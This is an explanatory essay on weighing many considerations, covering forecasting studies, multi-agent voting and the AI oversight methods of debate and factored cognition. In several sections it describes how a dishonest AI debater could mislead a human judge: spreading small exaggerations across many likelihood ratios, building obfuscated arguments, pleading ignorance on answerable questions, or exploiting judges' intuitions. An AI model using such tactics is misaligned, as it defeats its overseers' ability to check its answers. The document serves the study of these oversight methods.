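The evidence is also limited to questions that come up repeatedly and have outcomes that can be checked. Universities, for example, admit students every year, have the same kinds of facts about each applicant, and later see their grades. There are no comparable past cases from which to learn what predicts the success of cryonics. Dawes's method doesn't need data to set the weights, but someone still has to know which considerations matter and whether each one counts for or against.

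### When splitting an estimate helps

Evidence for sequence thinking comes from studies in which people estimate a quantity by splitting it into parts. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, examined when this improves accuracy. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting helped with nine problems in which the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not with six others. In their own experiments, with 280 people and 1,078 estimates, splitting again helped with extreme, uncertain quantities but often made estimates of other quantities worse.

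A simple model of errors explains both results. Suppose somebody multiplies four guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent. Some of the errors cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√4, or 4. The bakery owner's direct guess at how many loaves the neighboring city eats in a year might easily be wrong by a factor of 10, so estimating population, households and eating habits separately would help. But a direct guess at how many loaves the bakery itself will sell next month is probably within 20%, and four rough guesses would only add errors.

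Tetlock found that splitting a question into scenarios could also make forecasts worse. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1, as they should. He then split the question into many scenarios, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities then added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. Even after the foxes scaled their numbers back down, their forecasts were less accurate than before, and no better than the hedgehogs'.

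The foxes could imagine how each scenario might happen, so they gave each one a noticeable probability. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theory. This is Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, because the moderate probabilities made a list of alternatives look too likely rather than a chain look too unlikely.

### Delaying the overall judgment

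One compromise between fixed rules and impressions is to make separate ratings before forming an overall view. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, 2019) turns this into a procedure for company decisions, the Mediating Assessments Protocol.

To use the protocol, the bakery's owner would first list the few things that should decide the matter, such as demand, delivery, competition and staffing. They would do this before studying the evidence, so that a favourite argument could not determine the list. Different people would then rate each item on the facts, as independently as possible. They would compare each item with similar cases, for example by asking whether demand looks stronger than in most cities where such bakeries have expanded. The group would discuss each rating separately, and discuss whether to expand only once it had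 all the ratings.

This order is meant to keep the considerations independent. Someone who already likes the plan tends to interpret every later fact in its favour, so the first impression becomes a shared cause of all the ratings, much like the bubble in Sinick's start-up example. The problem is smaller if different people rate different items, although they may still share assumptions about the business.

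Kahneman had used a similar method to interview recruits in the Israeli army in the 1950s. The interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and these impressions predicted almost nothing about performance. Kahneman had them rate six traits one at a time, using factual questions about the recruit's past. When the interviewers complained that this turned them into robots, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the general impressions had. To his surprise, the final intuitive score did about as well as the sum.

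The protocol also leaves the last step to judgment, which is where the experts in Kuncel's comparison lost accuracy. The army result suggests that judgment is more accurate after careful separate ratings, but even then it was no more accurate than adding up the ratings. A company could also add up the ratings, and ask for a specific reason, such as the collapsed bridge, whenever the group wants to depart from the total. Testing the procedure on large company decisions would be difficult because they are rare and no two are alike.

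### Weak arguments that dilute strong ones

The judges in Dawes's example received a list of facts. In a debate or a political campaign, somebody presents the considerations as arguments, and people may combine these differently. A weak argument for a claim should raise its odds slightly, or leave them unchanged if it is worthless. In *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), Obermaier and Koch tested whether people react this way.

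In their second experiment, people rated their support for a railway project on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who read only a strong argument, that the project would cut a journey from 90 minutes to an hour, gave an average rating of 3.75. Those who read only three weaker arguments, that the new route would be quieter, with fewer curves and less vibration, gave it 2.70. Those who read all four arguments gave it 3.47, which lies between the other two ratings, as it would if people were averaging the arguments instead of adding them up.

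An experiment about renovating a swimming pool had the same result. Support was 4.32 when people read only that the new heating would save energy and reduce air pollution, and 4.04 when they also read about minor improvements like better lighting and removing scratches from tiles. But adding somewhat better arguments helped. In an experiment about medical check-ups for young adults, the strong argument that a check-up can detect disease early scored 3.56 alone, 3.11 with three feeble additions such as a free video about cholesterol, and 4.07 with three moderate ones such as advice on diet. In the first experiment, about a cultural centre, extra arguments also raised support, from 3.88 to 4.22. Obermaier and Koch think this was because readers found the supposedly weak arguments fairly strong.

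Averaging is sometimes the right method. If several people estimate the bakery's profits, the owner should average their estimates. Karnofsky's formula for combining perspectives is a weighted average for the same reason. But better lighting in a swimming pool is a benefit on top of the energy savings, so the two should be added. People may have been using a method that works for combining estimates but not for totaling benefits.

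A reader could also have a good reason to be less impressed. A hospital spokesperson who mentions a free video as a reason for a check-up may have run out of better reasons, whereas a reader who sees a single strong argument can assume that others exist. The experiments didn't examine why people changed their ratings. They also used topics that readers had little stake in, and always put the weak arguments first.

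Whatever the explanation, this is a problem for anyone defending a conclusion that rests on many small considerations. To persuade such an audience, they should present only the best few, even though the others are part of the reason the conclusion is true.

### Votes and discussion among AI models

AI models can answer the same question many times, so researchers can easily compare voting with discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven standard tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In one condition, the most common answer became the final answer. In the others, the copies first read some or all of each other's answers, or a combined response from a central copy, and revised their own over two to five rounds. Researchers call this "multi-agent debate", but unlike AI debate, it has no assigned sides and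 no judge.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy was right 72% of the time on average, the best form of discussion reached 74%, and a vote without discussion reached 77%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. The gap between voting and discussion was largest when Qwen did arithmetic. A single copy scored 81%, a vote scored 99%, and discussion in which every copy saw all the answers scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. Discussion did slightly better than voting in a few cases, such as Qwen's answers to medical questions.

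Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds each answer it sees to the tally. Suppose a copy's tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. It then sees five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the tally becomes 6 to 4, which is still 60%. Discussion can move a copy towards the truth or away from it, but the expected change is zero. A vote among five independent copies, each right 60% of the time, is correct about 68% of the time.

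The model assumes that copies count each other's answers without judging the reasons for them, so it leaves out the main way discussion is supposed to help. The experiments suggest that the language models behaved much like this, since the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly constant from round to round. The researchers also tried preventing copies from changing an answer once it was right, which raised Qwen's accuracy to about 83% after five rounds. This method requires knowing the answers already, and it also preserves lucky guesses, but the result suggests that copies often found the right answer and then abandoned it.

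Both models are small by current standards, but teams of AI agents also did poorly in later work with the more capable GPT-4.1. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent that had the same tools, across ten tests. At most one of the six did better than the single agent, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

Voting works when everyone sees the same evidence and makes different mistakes, but it fails when each member holds a different piece of the evidence. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a test in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but the facts that only one agent knew should have tipped the decision the other way. An immediate vote would therefore tend to be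 wrong, so the agents needed to discuss what they knew.

Most of the models Anthropic tested did this badly. After discussion, their groups chose the better option only 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose it about 85% of the time. Agents could weigh the evidence correctly when they had all of it, but in groups they had trouble sharing it and giving it enough weight against an apparent consensus.

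### How AI forecasters combine their answers

AI forecasting has improved quickly enough that these methods can be tested against skilled people. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots predict real events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A team of ten professionals answers some of the same questions. The bots score 0 if they do as well as the professionals and below 0 if they do worse.

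The best bots typically combine several forecasts. The winner in spring 2026 researched each question in several ways at once and aggregated the results of multiple runs. The highest-placed bot with public code, in eleventh place, took the median of forecasts from several companies' models. It included xAI's Grok partly because Grok's errors had a low correlation with the other models' errors. A median limits the influence of an extreme forecast. If five forecasts are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, the median is 30%, and it stays at 30% if the highest forecast is 99% instead.

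Metaculus combined forecasts from different bots in the same way, using the median for yes-or-no questions. In spring 2026 the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, effectively a tie with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The team of top bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

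These results are better evidence for combining forecasts than surveys of the bots' makers, which have given conflicting results. Metaculus listed aggregation among the best practices in 2025, based on one such survey. But in its spring 2026 survey, bots that aggregated several forecasts scored slightly lower than the others (correlation −0.19), while those that researched subquestions scored slightly higher (0.24). With only 41 bots in each comparison, both correlations could easily be due to chance, and the bots also differ in many other ways. Metaculus's team scores are much less affected by those differences because they compare the same bots alone and combined.

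On another test, ForecastBench, the AI systems may already forecast as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. This comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Metaculus's result depended on choosing the right ten bots, just as Dawes's equal weights depended on choosing the right facts. Metaculus could choose the bots because it had scored every one on other questions whose answers were already known. A supervisor who asks an AI system a question that nobody can ever check has no such record to choose by.

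## How debate and factored cognition break a question up, and the case that this favours chains

Researchers designed AI debate and factored cognition for questions a supervisor can't answer alone or score afterwards. Both methods break the question up until a person can judge a piece of it, but they choose and combine the pieces differently. These differences affect how well each method handles a question that depends on the combined weight of many considerations.

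### One path through the argument

In recursive debate, a debater states a claim along with smaller claims that support it. The opponent contests one of these, the debater supports it with still smaller claims, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the numbers from 0 to 7, which include four primes, and those from 8 to 15, which include two. She must overstate one half to reach seven, so she claims four and three. Bob contests the three. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob contests the two. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob contests the second claim, Alice says that 15 is prime,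 and the judge rules against her.

Bob contested three claims, which narrowed the range from 16 numbers to 8, then 4, then 2. With a trillion numbers he would have had to contest about 40. The judge only had to check some addition and decide whether one number was prime.

The judge can ignore the rest of the tree of possible arguments. If Alice's total had been right, she could have divided it truthfully every time and left Bob nothing to attack. Because it was wrong, at least one half had to be wrong at every stage, and Bob could follow the error down. Bob wanted to win and chose not to attack the other claims, so the judge accepts them. In the interview with Filan, Barnes stressed that a debate transcript shouldn't convince anyone by itself. It is convincing only to someone who assumes that the unchallenged answers were correct, and that assumption depends on how good the opponent is.

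One refuted step can settle the debate because Alice has vouched for all her claims and her total depends on each of them. In human debating competitions, by contrast, debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponents' arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule against a debater who has one flawed argument, even if the debater also made several others. Otherwise Bob would have to answer everything, and the debate could become as long as the whole tree.

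The debates between people at OpenAI showed that this needs careful rules. Barnes told Filan that in free-form exchanges, a debater with a flawed argument could dodge criticism or pretend that it was about something else. The debaters might also accuse each other of mistakes, and a judge who knew little physics couldn't tell which accusation to pursue. The researchers therefore let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose which part of the argument to examine. An honest debater would regain the points by reaching the mistake, while a dishonest one would keep losing points and find nothing.

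Another problem arose in a question about melting icebergs, when a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus an air bubble in another. The researchers' solution was to question a copy of the debater saved just after it made the ambiguous statement, because the copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. This only works with AI debaters, since people can't be copied.

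### Workers who see one piece

Factored cognition splits a question into parts that can be answered separately and, unlike debate, has no opposing sides. Barnes's example is choosing where to go on holiday. One copy of the traveller looks up the cost of flights, another the climate of each place, and a third the passport rules. None has to know what the others found. The traveller then reads their answers and picks a destination. The ideal version, called HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), has unlimited copies, each of whom can consult copies of their own.

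The traveller gets an answer from every branch, whereas a debate judge follows only one. But someone has to work through every branch, and the tree may need more levels than a debate. In a debate about the best of 1,000 destinations, one debater names a place and the other tries to name a better one. If the judge can compare any two places, two statements are enough. Without an opponent to find the better place, workers could compare places in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds.

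### The charge against both methods

The case that these methods favour chains is a reconstruction, because its parts come from different authors. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The answers to many important questions depend on the total weight of many considerations.
2. Debate and factored cognition need an explicit way to split such a question and an explicit rule for combining the parts.
3. The judge sees only a small sample of the parts.
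4. Judges will therefore get such questions wrong, or the AI systems will avoid answering them.

Irving and colleagues raised much of this themselves in 2018. They worried that many judgments require combining different lines of evidence, "while debate explores one line of evidence". They suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They thought this would work perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but weren't sure about other cases. They also proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack weak evidence only if the debater had overstated it.

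The count of primes shows that debate can check a total. Weighing evidence is also a kind of addition, because the logarithms of independent likelihood ratios add. So an opponent of the bakery's expansion could challenge the owner's odds of 3 to 1 by disputing one of the five ratios. The judge can check whether 15 is prime, but has no comparable way to check whether the phone calls deserve a ratio of 3 or 2.

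With five signs, the judge might still guess well enough. The problem is worse when there are many considerations and each counts for little. Suppose 100 independent considerations each have a true ratio of 1.02, which gives combined odds of about 7 to 1. A dishonest debater claims a ratio of 1.05 for each, which raises the combined odds to about 131 to 1. The opponent can contest any of the hundred, but the judge would then have to tell 1.05 from 1.02.

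An honest debater makes mistakes too. If each of their estimates is typically off by 0.03 in either direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.3. But the opponent will contest the most overstated of the hundred estimates, which is likely to be about 0.075 too high. The judge then sees a larger error than any the dishonest debater made, although the dishonest total is wrong by a factor of 18. A judge who tolerates errors large enough to accept the honest debater's estimates will accept the dishonest debater's as well.

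Factored cognition handles this better, because the person at the top sees an answer from every branch and can weigh them without a formal rule. To that extent, the second premise is too strong. Dividing the work can even help by keeping one first impression from influencing every answer, as in Kahneman's protocol for company decisions.

But the workers can easily miss a shared cause. In Sinick's start-up example, each worker could report truthfully on one sign without noticing the bubble. The person at the top could ask one worker to look for common causes, but that worker would need to see the other answers, so the task couldn't be independent of the rest. If the workers are all copies of one AI model, their errors are also likely to be correlated.

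Part of the charge is also that AI systems may avoid such questions, and one of debate's safeguards could encourage this. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that she couldn't counter. She could counter it with any advantage of Alaska that the judge can't compare with it, and when there are many considerations on both sides, she can nearly always find one. Supervisors would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice if a debater did so on a question it could have answered and its opponent couldn't show this.

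### Knowledge made of faint patterns

The case is strongest when a system's knowledge never took the form of an argument. Barnes gave Filan the example of two debaters who disagree about how to solve a physics problem. One thinks reasoning about energy is more likely than adding up forces to give the right answer, because it has worked better on past problems. The other reports the opposite.

In principle, the debaters could settle this the way they would settle a count of primes. The first would say how well the energy method did on each half of the training examples, and the second would dispute the claim about one half. But a system that learns efficiently keeps the habit without keeping a record of each case, so neither debater could say what happened in either half. Barnes thought better debate rules couldn't fix this.

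A system may also have many such habits. Suppose 1,000 independent patterns each favour a conclusion with a likelihood ratio of 1.01. One of them moves a probability of 50% to about 50.2%, and ten move it to 52.5%. All 1,000 together give odds of about 21,000 to 1. If the debater has time to describe only ten, the judge will think the question is almost evenly balanced.

The judge also can't just trust the total. If we treat the patterns as measurements and apply the formula for correlated errors, a correlation of just 0.01 between each pair makes the 1,000 patterns equivalent to only about 91 independent ones, and the odds fall to about 2.5 to 1. A correlation that small would be nearly impossible to see in any two patterns, so a dispute about one or two of them couldn't show whether the system should be almost certain or fairly doubtful.

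### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano proposed a way to handle such knowledge, called "learning the prior" or imitative generalization. The system searches once for a description of everything that can be learned from the data, written so that people can use it, instead of defending each habit in a debate. Barnes explained the method using photographs of dogs.

Some people who know nothing about dog breeds have to label photographs of dogs by breed. They have one set of photographs with correct labels, in which all the huskies happen to be on snow. An ordinary neural network trained on this set may learn to label any picture with a lot of white in it a husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass.

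Imitative generalization searches for a guidebook instead. For each candidate, people judge how plausible its instructions are before looking at the labels, and how probable each correct label would be if the instructions were true. The best guidebook has the highest score:

score = log(prior probability of the guidebook) + sum of log(probability of each correct label, given the guidebook)

One guidebook might define a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another as any dog on snow. Both fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sums are the same. People who know what dogs are find the first far more plausible, so it is chosen. They then use it to label new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labels. Other models can learn to predict people's judgments during the search, so nobody has to read every candidate guidebook.

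The sum in this formula is the kind of weighing that is difficult to do in a debate. Each example adds a little to a guidebook's score, and thousands of weak pieces of evidence can together determine which guidebook scores highest. Later debates can rely on the result. Someone deciding whether to use energy or forces can look up the guidebook's recommendation for that type of problem instead of going through the old problems again.

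The hard part is writing such a guidebook. Describing a husky takes a sentence, but AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned so much that a text containing all of it would be enormous, and people might not understand it. A guidebook could also consist only of the instruction "give the same answer as this neural network", which would fit the examples perfectly but explain nothing. People's prior should count against it, but this helps only if an understandable alternative does as well. One suggestion is to use a neural network with notes on what each part detects, such as fur or pointed ears, so that people can see whether it relies on sensible features.

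Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Barnes's account, is that people would have to judge how plausible the guidebook is as a whole. This is itself a hard weighing problem, because the guidebook's many claims would affect each other in complicated ways and people are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple statements. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that no version yet seemed likely to work in practice, although Christiano was somewhat optimistic.

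More recently, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from having learned facts that people haven't. They ask how debaters would learn what is true in the first place, whereas earlier theorists mostly asked whether the best possible debaters would tell the truth to a judge whose behaviour they already understood.

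In the model, a series of yes-or-no questions arrives. One debater proposes an answer and defends it, the other argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer, and they don't know beforehand which arguments will persuade the judge. The theory's measure is how often the proposed answer is wrong.

Opposing debaters don't always learn best. In one constructed example, two opposing debaters can be wrong half the time even though each follows a strategy optimal by its own standard, while two cooperating debaters are wrong at most once.

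Wrong verdicts by the judge can also lead to a larger number of wrong answers. In another example, cooperating debaters give fewer than nine wrong answers on average, however many questions they face, if the judge never errs. If the judge makes k wrong verdicts on average, they give at least 1.5k wrong answers on average, whatever their strategy. In general, if d is the fewest wrong answers debaters can guarantee with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can force errors proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number of errors is roughly k plus smaller terms.

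This matters for weighing because a judge will probably make more mistakes when assessing many faint considerations than when checking whether 15 is prime. But the model assumes that whoever defends the right answer always has a line of argument that wins, whatever the opponent replies. With 1,000 faint patterns there may be no such argument, so the theory doesn't yet cover the hardest case.

### Debate without splitting

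Some supporters of debate don't think its success depends on breaking questions into small pieces. Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021) starts from Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's theory that explicit reasoning evolved because people argue with each other. Speakers tried to persuade, and listeners got better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If that is right, a judge already has useful skills and could apply them to a broad argument with many strands, as well as to a single step.

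Yudkowsky replied that these skills evolved to cope with human persuaders, and that an AI system that searches much harder for convincing arguments will find ones that fool people in ways nobody can predict. Ngo agreed that judges would eventually fail, but hoped debate would first let them evaluate more complex arguments, perhaps for long enough to find a better solution to alignment.

Another reader thought the danger would be much smaller if the judge evaluated each step separately, as in a mathematical proof. This is a serious argument for chains, because a judge who weighs a whole case has to rely on an overall impression, which a debater can manipulate. Making debate better at weighing evidence may therefore also make it easier to abuse.

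Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* makes a different case for debate, one meant not to depend on imitating HCH, because Demski is unsure that HCH would give good answers. It assumes instead that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation, understandable to a person, of why the argument is bad. It also assumes that a dishonest reply to a defeater has a defeater of its own, and so on.

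In Demski's example, an AI system recommends a delivery route, and the judge approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. A second system can point out that the word has nothing to do with distance. Debate is useful here because it lets the judge correct such mistakes, even if nobody has divided the original question into parts.

A defeater can also apply to the whole argument. An opponent could tell the investor that all four reasons to buy into the start-up come from the same bubble. A worker assigned to only one reason would struggle to notice this. But Demski's assumption looks doubtful for the debater who raised each of 100 likelihood ratios from 1.02 to 1.05. The opponent can say that the total is too high, but no short explanation would show the judge why.

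Demski also worried that a losing debater would keep inventing replies in the hope of having the last word, and proposed rewarding debaters for conceding when they were beaten. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether this was necessary, and Demski later acknowledged that its benefit depended on strange assumptions. Shah withdrew his claim that the assumption about defeaters implied a form of factored cognition. So Demski's argument doesn't implicitly depend on splitting questions up, but its main assumption still needs support.

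### Whether ordinary thinking is factored too

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, thinks that people already split problems whenever they think for more than a moment. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 may not see the answer at once, but can see that 10 × 17 is 170 and 2 × 17 is 34, and add them. Someone choosing a Christmas present for a friend considers what the friend's hobbies are, or what the friend has complained about lately. If all extended thought works like this, critics can't claim that factored cognition differs from human thinking in splitting problems.

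Harth's account still leaves room for weighing by intuition. Each small step comes from a mental process that people can't inspect, such as suddenly remembering a friend's hobby. Judging how several answers add up could be another such step, and splitting the question further might not explain that judgment. Harth also notes that people often need many examples to develop an intuition. A worker with an hour for one task can't go through them, and a colleague who has the intuition can't easily convey it in a message.

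According to Harth, the real difference between the two is how often a person can switch between asking and answering. Each answer suggests a better question, so progress may compound. If a worker has time for 20 questions and each answer improves their understanding by 10%, their understanding ends up 6.7 times as good. A person thinking alone might gain only 0.1% from each question, but after 10,000 questions their understanding is about 22,000 times as good. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why excellent help with a few questions might not replace long thought by one person.

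Harth therefore became pessimistic about factored cognition. He put an 85% probability on Ought never demonstrating that people who don't know a subject, each working for at most 30 minutes, could solve the hardest exercise in a textbook on it. He was more hopeful about debate, because skilled debaters can begin with the best sub-questions instead of having to discover them one at a time.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, criticised the idea more bluntly in a 2022 post he called a rant. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that most real officials are trying to help, as HCH's workers would be, but bureaucracies still work badly because coordination is difficult and few problems divide cleanly. Another critic compared a person's knowledge to people who sit quietly in a meeting until somebody suggests an idea that one of them tried last week. A worker in factored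 cognition delivers a report and leaves, and may be gone by the time their knowledge becomes relevant.

Harth's point about ordinary thought doesn't answer this. Someone who splits a problem alone can notice halfway through that the split was bad, and still remember everything learned so far. Workers in an organisation have to pass that knowledge to each other in writing, and a worker who discovers something important may not know that anyone else needs it. When a question depends on scattered evidence, the details that would have changed the answer could be lost.

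These objections count more against amplification than against debate. Shah distinguishes a strong assumption, that a person can find a good way to split a question, from a weak one, that a person can check a split that somebody else has found. Amplification needs the strong assumption, while debate needs only the weak one because the debaters search for the split. A skilled debater might well see that the bank adviser's approval came from the phone calls, and could show this to the judge in two sentences. But even the weak assumption requires a split that can be checked. It can fail if some steps are too subtle to check, or if a dishonest debater has hidden an error among so many steps that nobody can find it. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses the second problem.

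## What formal results say about debating the weight of evidence

A judge who hears only part of the evidence will sometimes give the wrong verdict, and the rules of the debate affect how often. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) worked this out exactly for a small case, seventeen years before the proposal for AI debate.

Glazer and Rubinstein model a debate over a question with five aspects. Each aspect favours one of two answers, and the right answer is the one that at least three aspects favour. Two debaters know which answer each aspect favours, and each wants a different answer to win. The listener starts without this knowledge and has time for only two arguments. Each argument proves that one aspect favours the speaker's answer, so debaters can't lie but can leave things out. Since each aspect can favour either answer, there are 32 possible cases. Glazer and Rubinstein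 score a set of debate rules by counting the cases that end in the wrong verdict when both debaters play to win.

### What a reply leaves out

If only one debater speaks, and wins by proving any two aspects, the listener goes wrong in 10 cases, one for each pair that could be the only aspects in the speaker's favour. A better rule puts aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and aspects 4 and 5 in another, and requires two arguments from the same group. Any speaker with three favourable aspects has two in the same group, so a speaker who is right can always win. Under this rule, the listener goes wrong only in the 4 cases where the speaker has just two favourable aspects and both are in the same group. No rule for a single speaker makes fewer mistakes.

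If both debaters present one argument at the same moment, even the best rule gives an average of 5 wrong verdicts. If they take turns, the best rule gives 3:

| The first debater proves aspect | The second debater wins by proving aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 counts as an answer to the other, even though all five aspects have equal weight. A second debater who answers aspect 1 with aspect 3 reveals that they couldn't prove aspect 2. The listener can infer that aspects 1 and 2 favour the first debater and aspect 3 favours the second. The first debater is then right unless aspects 4 and 5 both favour the second, which happens a quarter of the time. A listener who called the debate a draw because each side made one argument would be ignoring this information.

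People may grasp this intuitively. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just proved that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with proof of an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another group chose Brussels. A city's location is irrelevant to the claim, but skipping the nearest city might suggest that education had got worse there too.

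Judging by a few proven arguments becomes less accurate as the number of considerations grows. In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet studied a single speaker with about 20 aspects. A speaker who can win by proving any three of 21 aspects will nearly always win, so the listener is wrong in almost half of all cases. They got better results by dividing the 21 aspects into seven groups of three and requiring the speaker to prove all three in one group. They report an error rate of 21% for this rule, although counting the cases directly gives about 27%. Both figures are well above the 12.5% error rate (4 cases in 32) for a single speaker with five aspects.

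In all these debates, the speakers can say only what they can prove. Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a debate without that restriction. The first debater names three aspects and claims, without proof, that all three are favourable. The second debater wins by proving that one isn't. The listener examines at most one aspect and still gets all 32 cases right. With 99 aspects, the first debater would name 50, and the listener would still examine at most one.

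AI debate relies on the same arrangement. It works perfectly here because the second debater knows which claims are false and can prove it beyond doubt. In debates about real evidence, the second debater often lacks that knowledge, conclusive proof, or both.

### Debating a total

Proof beyond doubt is hard to get when considerations differ in strength and nobody can measure that strength exactly. In an invented example, Alice and Bob agree on a list of 1,000 independent considerations. They score each one by the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, so the scores can be added. Bob's scores total 0, so he finds the evidence evenly balanced. Alice's total 9, so she finds that it multiplies the odds by e⁹, or about 8,100.

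Each debater states one subtotal for the first 500 considerations and another for the last 500. Since their totals differ by 9, their subtotals must differ by at least 4.5 in one of the halves. The debaters then split the half with the larger gap in the same way, and after ten rounds only one of the 1,000 considerations is left. The judge doesn't have to go through the list, only check the additions and decide who is right about that one consideration.

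This applies the method for counting primes to weights. It partly addresses the complaint that debate explores only one line of evidence, because the subtotals include all the considerations the judge never sees.

However, the last disagreement may be tiny. If Alice exaggerated one consideration by 9, the gap stays at 9 in every round, and the judge ends up with an absurd claim to assess. If she spread the same exaggeration evenly over all 1,000, the gap halves each round and ends at 0.009. Bob says the last consideration is worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and Alice says its ratio is 1.009. A judge who can distinguish scores only when they differ by at least 0.05 can't tell who is right, even though the debaters' overall odds differ by a factor of 8,100.

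If Alice spreads her exaggeration evenly, she can add up to 0.05 to each score without this judge noticing. Over 1,000 considerations, that adds up to 50, which multiplies the odds by about 5 × 10²¹. Over 20 considerations, it adds up to 1, which multiplies the odds by only 2.7. So the method suits a cluster of a few dozen substantial considerations much better than one made of many faint patterns.

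Averaging more judges' estimates can help if their errors are independent. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, so reducing it from 0.05 to 0.009 would take (0.05/0.009)², or about 31 judges.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat each human judgement as having some probability of being "yes", because different people would answer differently. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if shifting all these probabilities by a small amount shifts the probability of the final verdict by less than K times that amount. In a procedure with 1,000 steps, K can be about 1,000, because shifting each step's probability by a thousandth can add up to a different verdict. They prove that their debate needs a number of human judgements proportional to K².

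In the paper's example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study as badly flawed and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If the opposing system objects, human raters judge only that study, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. If shifting every judgement by 1% could completely change the review's conclusion, K is at least 100, and the debate needs about 10,000 times as many judgements as it would with a K of 1.

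### When nobody can find the mistake

The opponent in Glazer and Rubinstein's faultless debate also knew exactly which claims were false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to do if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice writes out every intermediate result of a calculation. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step against the two results it uses. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, and 20 of those only identify the step Bob chose. Checking a count of 99 votes this way takes the judge about the same amount of work whether the result is 50 to 49 or 99 to 0, because Bob can point directly to the error.

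Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit with an obfuscated argument. This is a false argument split into so many plausible steps that nobody, including its author, can find the faulty one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that an enormous number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors, and finding them would take far more computing power than either debater has. Alice divides the possible values of the smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten, and they repeat the process. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the false claim every time is one in a million.

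The problem also came up in the human debates that Barnes reported on in 2020. It is hard to fix by changing how the judge decides. If the judge sides with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob can say the same about any long argument that is correct. Nearly every step the judge checks will turn out to be right, whether or not the argument contains a mistake.

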